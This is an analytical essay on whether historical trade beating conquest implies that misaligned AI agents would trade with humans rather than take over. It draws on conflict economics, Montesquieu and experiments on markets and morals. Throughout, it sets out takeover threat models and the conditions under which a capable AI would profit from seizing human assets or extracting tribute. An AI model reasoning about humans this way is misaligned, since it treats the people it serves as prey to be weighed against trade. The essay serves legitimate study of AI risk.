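# Doux commerce and the decline of predation: does human history show that trade beats conquest?

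## The argument from peaceful human enrichment

Doux commerce (French for "gentle commerce") is the eighteenth-century thesis that commerce makes people and nations gentler and more peaceful. Its first defenders wrote when European states still drew much of their wealth from conquest, slavery and tribute. Today most people who get rich do so by making and selling things, and historians, economists and political scientists disagree about how much of that change commerce caused. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) care about the answer because it might indicate whether AI systems with goals unlike human ones would also find trade more attractive than a violent takeover.

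A person can get wealth by producing it, exchanging something for it, or taking it through force or the threat of force. The third way is predation, which includes robbery, enslavement, tribute and conquest. Conquest is predation by an organised group that takes control of another group's territory, people or assets. Exchange creates value because each side gets something it values more than what it gives. Suppose a farmer would sell a sack of grain for anything above 4 coins, and a smith would pay anything up to 10. A sale at 7 leaves each of them 3 coins better off, and economists call the combined 6 the gains from trade. If the smith steals the sack instead, he is 10 better off and the farmer is 4 worse off, so the smith gains more than he would by buying it. The combined gain is still 6, but theft also wastes resources on the smith's club and the farmer's locks, and the farmer plants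 less grain the next year.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by acting in the world, rather than only answering questions. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. The fear is that misaligned agents with enough power would treat people the way the thieving smith treats the farmer.

### Ability and motive

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that such power does not require machines far cleverer than people. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about the computation a human-level AI would need, he noted that training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Whoever trains the first one would therefore already have enough hardware to run, by his estimate, several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the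 staff of Google or of Intel, over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and perhaps reach the billions. The estimate depends on Cotra's framework and on a guess that such AI arrives around 2036, but the argument would still hold if the estimate were much too high, since a tenth as many copies would still be tens of millions of skilled workers.

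Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, for whatever reason, and considers only who would win. Others have asked whether AIs would have a motive to do so. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI and economics, has been the most persistent of those who argue that AIs would trade with humans instead. He set out much of his position in 2024 in comments on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been debated. The comments were on a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone.

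The post, Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), is a reply to people who expect superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. A superintelligence that could capture all of the Sun's output would give up only about 0.000000045 per cent of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Yudkowsky pointed out that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Barnett answered that workers regularly get more than $77 from billionaires by working for them.

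He thinks AIs could do likewise, because they will arise within an existing system of law and property and, unlike animals, will be able to talk to people and make contracts. Barnett argues that an agent that killed people for what they have would face three deterrents. It would have to fight its victims, it would have to overcome the norms and legal structures that protect them, and other agents, including AIs, would come to see it as violent and untrustworthy. These deterrents only have to outweigh the gain, so they need not be large. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but does not, presumably because it would gain so little. Barnett is relying on a common view in social science that war usually leaves the parties worse off than compromise would. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from the same view but reaches a gloomier conclusion.

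Barnett's argument relies on self-interest rather than kindness. He imagines a man without any altruism who obeys the letter and spirit of the law, because people who exploit loopholes lose trading partners and allies and risk prison. To his neighbours he looks like any other decent citizen. An AI could be as misaligned as this man and still be as easy to live with. But Barnett acknowledges that the man would sacrifice someone's life for a dollar if respecting other people's rights stopped serving his interests.

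### The argument in steps

Barnett does not lay the argument out formally, and others hold weaker or stronger versions of it. Spelled out, it needs three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans today mostly get rich by peaceful means.
2. Identifiable mechanisms explain why they do.
3. The same mechanisms would bind AI agents, misaligned ones included.
4. So AI agents would probably trade with humans and not rob or conquer them.

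Without the mechanisms, the argument is only an extrapolation from one kind of agent to a very different kind. The kind of mechanism also matters. If people kept the peace out of fellow feeling, their conduct would be no guide to how machines without it would behave. Seth Herd, another participant in the LessWrong thread, made roughly this argument. He said that competitive capitalism works for humans because they compete on a fairly even footing and have some concern for one another, and that it will stop working for them when those conditions end. Barnett replied that people protect Jeff Bezos's property because a norm that let them seize it could later be used against them, not out of kindness.

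History partly supports the sceptics about kindness. The same dispute arose on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a summary of a paper by Leonard Dung, a philosopher who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. A defender of the trade view commented that people in 1500 presumably had empathy too, and fought more wars, so empathy can hardly explain why the present is calmer. That seems right about the change, but it leaves open whether peace could survive among agents with no empathy at all. The opposing commenter thought that without empathy humans would have fought even more, both then and now.

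The defender of trade in the Dung discussion suggested that the twenty-first century has been relatively peaceful because people are richer and have more to lose, economies depend more on distant trade, populations are older, and women vote. But the commenter put little confidence in any of these explanations and admitted to being very uncertain about the cause. That admission damages the argument, because someone who does not know what keeps humans peaceful cannot say whether it will also affect AI agents.

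The economist Garett Jones, much like Barnett, has argued that the powerful today find it better to trade with the powerless than to destroy them. The LessWrong post *AGI and war* replies that human labour and skill now account for most of the value of production, more than natural resources and physical capital. A conqueror who kills the inhabitants therefore destroys the most valuable part of what he has conquered. Machines that did the same work more cheaply would remove this reason for restraint, whether or not other reasons remained.

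### What "usually" counts

Barnett had written that "people usually choose to trade" when they want things from each other, even when one side is much stronger. Another commenter objected that only 8 per cent of the last 3,500 years were entirely without war. The critic added that the present calm depends on international law and on an economy in which skilled labour is expensive and resources are cheap, and that advanced AI would reverse those prices. Barnett answered that his claim was about "the usual method people use to get things that they want". Many peaceful dealings take place even in years when there is a war. Barnett also asked for an explicit theory of why the world is peaceful now before he would believe that the peace must end. That is a fair demand, and it applies at least as much to anyone who expects the peace to last.

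Barnett is right about the statistic. The figure is poorly sourced. Legion Magazine credits the New York Times, in 2003, with a count of 268 peaceful years out of 3,400. A similar tally over 3,421 years appears in Will and Ariel Durant's *The Lessons of History*, and IPI's *We want world peace so why is it so elusive* (2022) notes that the Durants give no footnote for it. Even a sound count would measure the wrong thing, because it would treat a year as peaceful only if there was no war anywhere. If 200 states each had an independent 1.25 per cent chance of being at war each year, only about 8 per cent of years would be free of war, even though each state would be at peace for 79 years in 80.

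But the reply succeeds by counting interactions, a convenient unit that makes almost any society look peaceful. Even a slave-owner in ancient Rome bought his bread and paid his barber. Counting wealth instead can reverse the result. If a ruler makes a million purchases at $10 each and then seizes a province worth $10 billion, 99.9999 per cent of his dealings are trades, but 99.9 per cent of the wealth he acquires comes from conquest.

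The relevant frequency for a takeover is narrower still. It is the share of agents who took everything when they had a real chance to do so at little risk to themselves. A million peaceful purchases are very weak evidence about that share, since none of the buyers could have seized the city. Yudkowsky makes a related point about an easygoing friend who seems to have no wish to rule the universe. Nobody has offered it to him, so his restraint reveals little about how he would respond to the offer. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, much as rebels avoid hopeless uprisings, and anyone who tallied their interactions during that period would find them excellent trading partners.

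Everyday purchases, such as bread, are not evidence for either side, and the record of high-stakes choices is mixed. Countries with tiny armies, or none, live in peace beside great powers, which supports Barnett. The European arrival in the Americas supports Yudkowsky, because the newcomers took the inhabitants' land when they could have traded and left it to them.

Barnett claims only that war is usually, though not always, more costly than trade. He is arguing against the idea that clever AIs will automatically turn violent unless they share human values. In the Dung discussion, the defender of trade accepted that human irrationality might plausibly start a war with AIs, defining "plausibly" as a chance above 10 per cent, but doubted that the two sides would split neatly into humans and machines. A chance of that size is consistent with "usually", but it is far too high if humanity might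 lose.

### Why gains from trade do not secure trade

Both camps accept that trade creates value, but this does not guarantee that anyone will trade. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose two parties meet once, each with goods that the other wants. Each can cooperate by handing over its goods as agreed, or defect by keeping them and grabbing what it can. The first number in each cell is the first party's payoff.

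| | Second party cooperates | Second party defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First party cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First party defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second party cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting yields more in both cases, and the second party faces the same payoffs. So two calculating parties get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated, and this can happen even if neither is malicious or confused. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs. A more valuable trade may not help either. If the reward for mutual cooperation rose from 3 to 4, each party would still get more by defecting against a cooperator, which yields 5.

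The table also shows where Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree. Barnett in effect denies that predation is worth 5 after subtracting the losses from fighting, legal penalties and lost trust. If it is worth less than 3, the best response to a cooperating partner is to cooperate. Two parties who distrust each other could still end up with 1 each, because cooperating with a defector still yields 0. Yudkowsky grants that Earth's sunlight would add very little to a superintelligence's income. But he expects an AI that does not care about people to take it anyway, because humans are unlikely to use the light to make anything the AI would value more than what it could make itself. The table also assumes that each party can hurt the other equally, which matters when Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein apply the same game to humans and AI agents.

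Some humans now get rich peacefully, so something must have changed the payoffs or how often people meet. Commerce itself may have made a living partner worth more than his plundered goods. A state may have punished those who take, once it had a monopoly on violence, meaning a successful claim to be the only legitimate user of force in its territory. Or reputation may have discouraged cheating, because a trader who cheats struggles to find partners later. Whichever it was, it worked on humans, who die within a century, have one body each, own labour that others need, and differ rather little in strength.

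## When taking pays better than trading

Mainstream economics has mostly studied production and exchange rather than predation, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer observed in *The Dark Side of the Force* (2001). From the late 1980s, Hirshleifer, Herschel Grossman, Stergios Skaperdas and others built models in which self-interested parties can both produce and take, with no court or police force to stop them. Trygve Haavelmo had built such a model in 1954, but it had no discernible influence, according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas's survey of the field, *Economics of Conflict* (2007). Economists can use these models to work out when the smith would rather steal the farmer's grain than buy it.

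### Guns and butter

Each party starts with some resources, such as labour and land, and divides them between production ("butter") and preparation for fighting ("guns"). Guns feed nobody, but they raise the odds of winning. Economists call the formula that turns both sides' guns into odds a contest success function. The most common one is

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

where p₁ is the first side's chance of winning, G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' guns, and m measures how decisive an advantage in guns is. If the first side has 200 guns and the second has 100, the first wins two times in three when m is 1, and eight times in nine when m is 3.

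Suppose two equal parties have 100 units of resources each, m is 1, and the winner takes everything both produce. Each does best by putting 50 units into guns. Together they produce 100 units of butter, and each has an even chance of getting it, so each can expect 50. If neither had armed, they would have produced 200 and could have had 100 each. Each loses the same 50 units even if they never fight and divide the butter according to the odds.

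Under this formula, the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' guns, so the sides can't both stay disarmed, because the first to get a gun would win everything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this unrealistic and proposed a second formula, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' guns. An unarmed side then keeps something, since real victors get tired, have poor information and have to find the spoils. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 100, and the first unit of fighting effort raises a side's share by one percentage point. The side gains 1, which only equals the effort it used, so neither side arms. If the prize were worth 200, the same unit would gain 2, and both sides would arm.

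So the choice of formula determines whether the models allow unarmed peace, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of nobody who had estimated such a formula from data. The models are more useful for showing whether a change would push people toward or away from fighting than for predicting how much they will fight.

Whether predation is worthwhile depends on defences as well as weapons. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) modelled fortifications separately from offensive weapons and looked for conditions in which nobody acquires offensive weapons and all property is secure. Their companion paper, *Predation and Accumulation* (1995), followed a family of producers over generations. At first the family tolerates some predation, but later its property becomes so insecure that it builds enough fortifications to deter predators. The generations that deter predation accumulate capital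 more slowly than the earlier generations that tolerated it.

### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones, even though the richer side can afford more guns, because the poorer side has reason to put a larger share of what it has into fighting.

If one of the same two parties instead has 140 units and the other has 60, each still buys 50 guns. The rich side has 90 units left for production and the poor side has 10, so they again produce 100 units of butter and each can expect 50, which erases the rich side's advantage. The poor side spends most of its resources on guns because it couldn't produce much anyway, and most of what it might win is the other side's output. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, found support for this paradox in 24 laboratory experiments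 with 279 people.

A larger gap in resources weakens the effect, and a high m can reverse it. Suppose the parties have 180 and 20. With m at 1, the poor side puts all its resources into guns and can expect about 43 units of butter, more than doubling its income, while the rich side can expect about 94. With m at 4, the poor side still puts everything into guns but can expect only about 10, against 132 for the rich side. Hirshleifer accepted that the richer side gains ground when conflict is decisive enough.

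Differences in skill have a similar effect. If one party is four times as productive as the other and m is 1, the less productive party buys twice as many guns and wins two times in three, because it gives up less butter for each gun. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why kings, lords and knights lived better than the people who fed them. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992), Skaperdas had already found that the lower the market value of its resources, the more power a party tends to have.

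These examples are less encouraging than they might seem for humans who have to live beside richer and more productive AI agents. In the examples, a unit of resources gives either side the same fighting strength, but an AI that designed better weapons would get more strength from each unit. The poor side in the last example also puts everything it has into guns, which people can't do because they need to eat.

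Internal discipline matters too. In a later model of Hirshleifer's, the mix of producing and fighting suddenly breaks down once m rises above 1. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, replied that this holds for parties that act as one, but that the mix survives much more decisive fighting if each side consists of individuals who would each rather leave the fighting to the others. Human armies have always had this collective action problem, but a million copies of one AI with the same goal might not.

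### The break-even point

A simpler calculation is enough when a strong agent is deciding whether to attack. Suppose its neighbour owns assets worth 100. A fight would destroy 30 per cent of them, and the attack has an 80 per cent chance of success and costs 20 whether or not it succeeds. The attacker's expected gain is 0.8 × 70 − 20 = 36.

The alternative is to leave the neighbour alone and trade with it indefinitely. If the trade brings in 4 a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, it is worth 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 today, and the agent should trade. If it brings in only 1 a year, it is worth 20, and the agent should attack. The two options are equal at 1.8 a year. In general, attack pays better when

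p(1 − d)W − c > v / r

where p is the chance of success, d the share of the assets that the fight destroys, W their value, c the cost of the attack, v the yearly profit from trade and r the interest rate.

| Change to the example | Expected gain from attack | Yearly trade profit that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 1.80 |
| Chance of success 95% | 46.5 | 2.33 |
| Only 5% destroyed | 56 | 2.80 |
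| Attack costs 5 | 51 | 2.55 |
| All three of these | 85.25 | 4.26 |
| Interest rate 12%, nothing else | 36 | 4.32 |

Winning more often, more cheaply or with less damage is not enough on its own to make it worth attacking a neighbour whose trade brings in 4 a year, but all three together are. An agent that becomes much stronger will probably gain all three at once.

Barnett's three deterrents (the victim's resistance, the law and the distrust of other agents) mostly belong in c. A small c is enough to protect Costa Rica, but protecting everything humans own would require a much larger c.

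How much of a victim's wealth survives a seizure depends on what kind of wealth it is. In these terms, *AGI and war* argues that skilled labour keeps d, the loss from seizure, high today, and that d would fall if machines could do the same work. The yearly profit v would fall too, unless humans still had something to sell.

Patience can favour either trade or attack. In the table, a high interest rate, which means that the agent cares less about the future, is enough to make attack the better choice. That suggests that patient agents will trade, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) rely on the long run in this way in *AI Rights for Human Safety* when they argue that repeated trade is worth far more than destroying the other side now. But stolen assets can last as long as a trading relationship. Suppose the neighbour's 100 consists of land that yields 5 a year, and trade with the neighbour is worth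 2 a year. At 5 per cent interest, trade is worth 40 and the attack 36, so the agent trades. At 2.5 per cent, trade is worth 80, but the land is now worth 200 and the attack 0.8 × 140 − 20 = 92, so the more patient agent attacks.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas found another reason why patience can favour war. Two parties that settle this year must arm against each other again next year, whereas a party that destroys its rival can stop arming. Suppose they contest 200 units in each of two years, m is 1, the odds are even, and they value next year as much as this one. War destroys 10 per cent of the resource in both years and permanently eliminates the loser. Once both have armed for the first year, fighting gives each side an expected 90 units a year, or 180 in total. Settling gives each side 100 this year and 55 next year, after subtracting 45 for guns, or 155 in total, so both prefer war. They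 would settle if war destroyed more than 20 per cent. If they valued next year only half as much, they would settle if war destroyed more than about 14 per cent, so here too more patient parties are more willing to fight.

The example leaves out trade between the two sides, and a large enough v would restore peace. Still, an AI with no fixed lifespan might plan much further ahead than any human ruler, and its longer planning horizon alone would be no reason to expect it to be peaceful.

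### The bargaining range

Besides attacking or trading as before, the agent can threaten to attack. Because war destroys value, there are usually peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, and these make up the bargaining range.

Suppose two sides dispute assets worth 100, war would destroy 20 per cent of them, and each side is equally likely to win. Each can expect 40 from fighting, which is half of what would remain, so neither would accept a deal worth less. A peaceful deal also preserves the 20 that war would destroy. Any split between 40–60 and 60–40 therefore leaves both sides better off than war, and sharing the 20 equally gives each side 50.

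Now suppose war would destroy only 1 per cent, and one side wins 95 per cent of the time. The strong side expects 94.05 from fighting and the weak side expects 4.95. A bargaining range still exists, but it is only 1 wide. The weak side can get at most 5.95, because the strong side would do better by fighting than by conceding more.

Both examples predict peace, but very different lives for the weaker side. The damage war does is a reason to expect a settlement, but not a fair one. Barnett's claim that compromise usually beats war could be correct even if humans were left with about 6 per cent of what the two sides were disputing. Farming now takes up roughly a third of the world's land, so humans left with 6 per cent of the land would face famine unless they first learned to grow food on far less of it.

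How much the weak side can demand depends on how much harm it can do. If the strong side would also lose 10 in the war, the weak side could demand nearly 16. In this calculation, being deserving or needing the assets more doesn't increase what it can demand.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas give other reasons to settle besides avoiding destruction. Most people dislike large gambles, and would take a certain 50 over an even chance of 100 or nothing. A victor who drives out the inhabitants may also end up with too much land and too few workers, while the loser has the opposite problem. Whether an AI would dislike gambles depends on its goals. One that valued every additional unit of resources as much as the last would be indifferent between the certain 50 and the gamble.

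Each side must also stay armed under a settlement to protect its share. If two equal parties have 100 units each, war would destroy 30 per cent of the output, and they divide the gains from avoiding war equally, each buys about 41 guns, compared with 50 for a war. By contrast, Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, found that guarding a settlement took more weapons than fighting did in a model where the damage depends on the arms. The extra weapons needed to keep the peace then give both sides a reason to fight.

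Wars also break out when there is a deal both sides would prefer to fighting. Each side has reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can be sure what the other would accept. Or one side may expect the other to break the deal later, which economists call a commitment problem.

### Tribute

The neighbour whose trade was worth only 1 a year can now avoid attack by paying the attacker. An attack on it is worth 36 and trade with it 20, so a payment worth 16, or 0.8 a year at 5 per cent interest, would make peace at least as good for the attacker. If the neighbour fights, it has only a 20 per cent chance of keeping the 70 that survives, which is worth 14. It would therefore give up as much as 86 of its 100, or 4.3 a year, to avoid the attack, even without counting its own profits from trade. Any payment between 0.8 and 4.3 a year leaves both sides better off than war.

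The neighbour whose trade was worth 4 a year needn't pay anything, because an attacker would give up 80 to gain 36, so its threat isn't believable. Trade protects the weak from extortion as well as from attack, but only if the strong side would lose more by ending the trade than it could gain by force.

Such a payment is tribute, which is predation even if nobody fights. Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in 1985, in a passage that Baliga and Sjostrom quote, that both sides would usually do better "if the expected loser compensated the expected victor" and they skipped the war. In an extreme case from Hirshleifer's 1989 paper, one party values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, and the odds depend on the difference in effort. The first spends about 66 on fighting. The second does best by spending nothing, so it gives up without resistance and keeps 6.7 per cent.

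Taxation can work in the same way. A ruler who could seize the whole harvest may instead take a third of it every year, because a farmer who keeps the rest will plant again. Taxation is closer to trade when the farmer gets something in return, such as protection from other rulers. Forced labour is closer to conquest. The master controls the worker's person and pays for food and guards instead of wages. This is profitable as long as the work is worth more than the upkeep and a free worker would cost more. In all these cases the victim is worth more alive and working than dead, and the victim's labour creates real value. More generally, Skaperdas found in 1992 that cooperation is consistent with one party dominating the other.

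These arrangements complicate the argument from peaceful enrichment, because it covers only trade and violent takeover. An agent can keep the peace for centuries and still take most of what its subjects produce. Counting wars would make those centuries look peaceful, and counting transactions might even make the taking look like exchange.

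## Whether commerce makes people gentler

In the models of producing and fighting, people's tastes are fixed, so the smith steals the grain whenever he gains from it. The French judge and political writer Montesquieu thought that trading could change the smith himself, and his *The Spirit of Laws* (1748) gave the doux commerce thesis its best-known form.

### Montesquieu's three claims

Later writers usually quote the first chapter of book 20 of *The Spirit of the Laws* for the line that commerce cures "destructive prejudices". Montesquieu was making a claim about manners, which he held are gentle wherever there is commerce, almost as a general rule. He reasoned that trade spread knowledge of how other nations live, and that people benefited from the comparison. But in the same chapter he granted Plato's complaint that commerce corrupts pure manners, though he thought it softens barbarous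 ones.

Montesquieu also argued that commerce tends to lead nations to peace, because two countries that trade come to depend on each other, one having an interest in buying and the other in selling. Whether trade has in fact kept states from war is a separate empirical question. Montesquieu doubted, however, that commerce unites individuals as it unites nations. Where people live by commerce alone, he thought, they put a price on even the smallest kindness. They acquire an exact sense of justice, which keeps them from robbery but also from generosity. He observed that hospitality is very rare in commercial countries and common among peoples who live by banditry.

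In Book 21, Montesquieu argues that commerce also restrained rulers. Medieval kings robbed Jewish merchants and moneylenders more or less at will. He tells of King John of England having a man's teeth pulled out, one a day, until on the eighth day the man paid 10,000 marks of silver. Jewish merchants responded, he says, by inventing the bill of exchange, a written order to pay a sum in another city. Merchants who held their wealth in such paper could send it abroad before the king's men arrived, so confiscation was no longer profitable and rulers had to govern more moderately. Historians now treat the story of the bill's invention as a legend, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who invented it.

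It depends on the ruler letting the paper circulate. The Montesquieu scholar Céline Spector points out that Montesquieu thought Russia could not escape despotism through trade, because commerce requires currency exchange and exchange contradicted all of Russia's laws.

### Character and incentive

Of these claims, only the one about manners requires commerce to change people's character. Mutual need and movable wealth change their incentives.

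The difference matters when robbery is more profitable than trade. In the earlier break-even example, attacking a neighbour whose trade brings in 1 a year is worth 36, and trading with it is worth 20. Someone who is peaceful only because peace is usually more profitable would attack, but someone who would give up more than 16 to avoid killing would not. If commerce softens character, it presumably works through sympathy, habit or shame, so it could not soften a machine that lacks these. An AI trained on human writing might acquire something similar, but from its training rather than from trade. Incentives, by contrast, can restrain any agent that has goals and can weigh gains against losses.

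Montesquieu wrote that people are fortunate when their passions tempt them to be wicked but it is in their interest not to be. The economist Albert Hirschman used that sentence as the epigraph of *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), his history of the early political arguments for capitalism. Hirschman argued that seventeenth-century writers had lost faith in preaching and repression as cures for the violent passions of princes, and began to hope that one passion could hold the others in check. They settled on the love of money, which they called "interest" and thought calm, steady and therefore predictable. The Scottish economist Sir James Steuart compared a modern economy to a watch, which a ruler will break if he handles it roughly.

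Hirschman found it strange that anyone called commerce gentle while the slave trade was at its height. He also ended the book with nineteenth-century writers who feared that commerce would make people too docile. According to Public Books' *B-Sides*, a recent essay on the book, they worried that people who value comfort and calm above freedom will accept a despot. Such people would be peaceful in much the same way as the tribute-payers in the earlier examples.

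### The self-destruction thesis

Markets may also weaken the morals they rely on. *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (Hirschman, 1982) calls this the self-destruction thesis and contrasts it with doux commerce. The economist Fred Hirsch, one of its proponents, argued in the 1970s that markets depend on honesty and restraint inherited from an older, largely religious morality. Contracts work because most people keep their word even when they could get away with breaking it. A society that teaches everyone to calculate their own advantage gradually loses that honesty and restraint.

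Other writers have thought markets too weak to affect morals much either way. Fourcade and Healy's review, *Moral Views of Market Society*, found that all three views persist in current scholarship. Hirschman suspected that the optimists and the pessimists could both be right, because a market society might deplete its moral basis and replenish it at the same time. His idea is plausible, but almost any trend in morals would be consistent with it.

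### Experiments on fairness and morals

The best-known evidence that commerce makes people gentler comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues. In a first round of studies, published from 2001, they ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with an anonymous partner. If the partner refuses, both get nothing. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru, who at the time did little business outside their families, to 58 per cent among the Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more, but also where they made their living by working together, as in Lamalera.

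A high offer in this game may only show that the proposer fears a refusal. In a second round, published in 2010, Henrich and colleagues added the dictator game, in which the partner has to take whatever he gets. They measured a society's involvement in markets by the share of calories that households bought. They estimated that people in a society that bought all its food and followed a world religion would give about 23 percentage points more than people in one that bought none and followed a local religion.

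Whether people give money to a stranger who can't retaliate is about as good a measure of character as an experiment can provide. But the comparison covers only 15 populations. Markets and world religions often arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and traders may prefer to deal with people who were already fair. The experiment also tests whether people share a windfall, not whether they would refrain from robbing someone.

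A German experiment seemed to show the opposite effect. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech let people choose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a laboratory mouse. Among those who decided alone, about 46 per cent took the money. Others were sellers who bargained with buyers over how to split €20, and a mouse was killed if they made a deal. About 72 per cent of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less when they faced a single buyer, and 76 per cent when there were several buyers and sellers.

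Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later reproduced the gap but attributed it to repetition. The traders had faced the choice repeatedly and the people deciding alone only once, and the gap disappeared when those deciding alone also chose repeatedly. The mouse was also not a party to the deal, so even if markets do make people callous towards outsiders, buyers and sellers might still treat each other well.

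In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues examined how much any single experiment of this kind can prove. They invited research teams to design tests of whether competition changes moral behaviour, picked 45 of the 95 designs at random, and spread 18,123 online participants across them. Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but the results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain. Two competent teams could therefore run one experiment each and reach opposite conclusions, and Huber and colleagues think firm answers will need far larger collections of designs. Competition is only one part of commerce, but the result is a reason to distrust confident claims in either direction, including those based on the mice.

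### Shares and votes

Commerce can also change what people believe about the cost of conflict. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, tested this in Israel before the election of March 2015. They randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish voters to a control group or to a group that received $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian shares, or vouchers to buy shares. The investors could trade a little every week for up to seven weeks. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys, and only one participant mentioned the election when asked the study's purpose.

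In the control group, 24.8 per cent voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart peace talks, and 35.8 per cent for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of them. Among those offered assets, the figures were 30.9 and 31.2 per cent. The sample contained too many centrists, who change their votes easily. After correcting for this, Jha and Shayo still found that the left gained 4.3 points and the right lost 5.1. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

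Hopes of a profit don't explain the shift. The researchers had made a third of the investors cash out just before the election, and this group shifted at least as much as the rest. There is also little sign that investors grew warmer towards Arabs. They were somewhat more willing to cooperate with Israeli Arabs in politics, business and social life, but only the political result was statistically significant. Investors became more likely to expect a peace agreement to help Israel's economy. That expectation and greater attention to economic issues accounted for about 30 per cent of the increase in support for peace initiatives.

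Most of the effect therefore remains unexplained, and a vote for peace talks does not guarantee peace. But the part that Jha and Shayo can explain looks more like people learning that conflict would harm their interests than people becoming gentler. An agent without sympathy could learn the same thing, provided that conflict really would harm its interests.

### India's medieval ports

The most detailed evidence on incentives comes from South Asian towns. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, begins by noting that trading minorities, such as the Chinese in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe, have repeatedly suffered violence from the people they traded with, which is hard to reconcile with Montesquieu's view. But Hindus and Muslims lived together fairly peacefully for centuries in the ports of medieval India.

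In Jha's model, outsiders can move elsewhere more easily than locals. If both groups sell the same things, a strong local who attacks an outsider takes the victim's goods and frightens off a competitor. If the outsiders supply something that the locals lack, driving them out makes it scarcer and more expensive. But this protects them only while the locals can neither copy nor seize whatever makes the outsiders useful. Locals can seize land, machines and money, and in time they can learn most skills.

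Muslim merchants in the ports had an advantage over Hindus because only Muslims could take part in the largest textile market in the world, which had grown out of the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. Hindus couldn't steal the Muslims' network of relationships or build a rival one of that size. They could build one on land, because a chain of local merchants can cover a long route in short stages, which is seldom possible at sea.

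Jha adds that both groups must share the gains. A small minority with a monopoly gets rich, and in a bad year its wealth may tempt neighbours who care more about surviving the winter than about future trade. Any Muslim could join the pilgrimage trade, so merchants competed and local people got better prices. *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, Rocking Our Priors' summary of an interview with Jha, also lists the weaker group's ability to leave or stop producing, which makes its threat to withdraw believable.

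The break-even example shows why seizing and copying both matter. Suppose half of the same neighbour's 100 consists of business contacts that a robber can't take. An attack is then worth 0.8 × 35 − 20 = 8, less than the 20 from trade, so the agent trades. If the agent later learns to do without the contacts, trade is worth nothing, and an attack worth 8 is better than leaving the neighbour alone.

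Commerce does not require anyone to forgive or forget. In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu pilgrimage centre of Somnath and killed a great many of its people. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted temple land to a Muslim merchant from Hormuz so that he could settle in the port next door. They knew that Muslim traders would bring taxes and business.

Jha tested whether such arrangements had lasting effects by identifying 59 towns that had traded overseas independently of Europeans before the eighteenth century and counting Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950.

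| | Medieval ports | Natural harbours that did not become medieval ports | All towns that were not medieval ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towns | 59 | 53 | 476 |
| Towns with at least one riot | 10% | 17% | 42% |
| Average riots per town | 0.14 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Average deaths per town | 0.14 | 88.9 | 23.3 |

After adjusting for geography and medieval history, Jha found that the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any. They were also poorer and more religiously mixed, which usually goes with more violence. The raw difference between the ports and other natural harbours is smaller. Riots occurred in 6 of the 59 ports and 9 of the 53 other harbours, and one or two very violent places must account for most of the riots and deaths in the middle column.

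Evidence from other kinds of town fits this theory better than the idea that trade makes people peaceful in general. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy the Muslim networks, were if anything more prone to riots. So were towns with Mughal mints, which were rich but where Hindus and Muslims probably competed for the same patrons. Ports of the colonial period, when Muslims had lost their advantage at sea, were no calmer than other towns. Thirteen medieval ports that had since silted up were about as peaceful as the other medieval ports, so continuing trade can't explain the peace.

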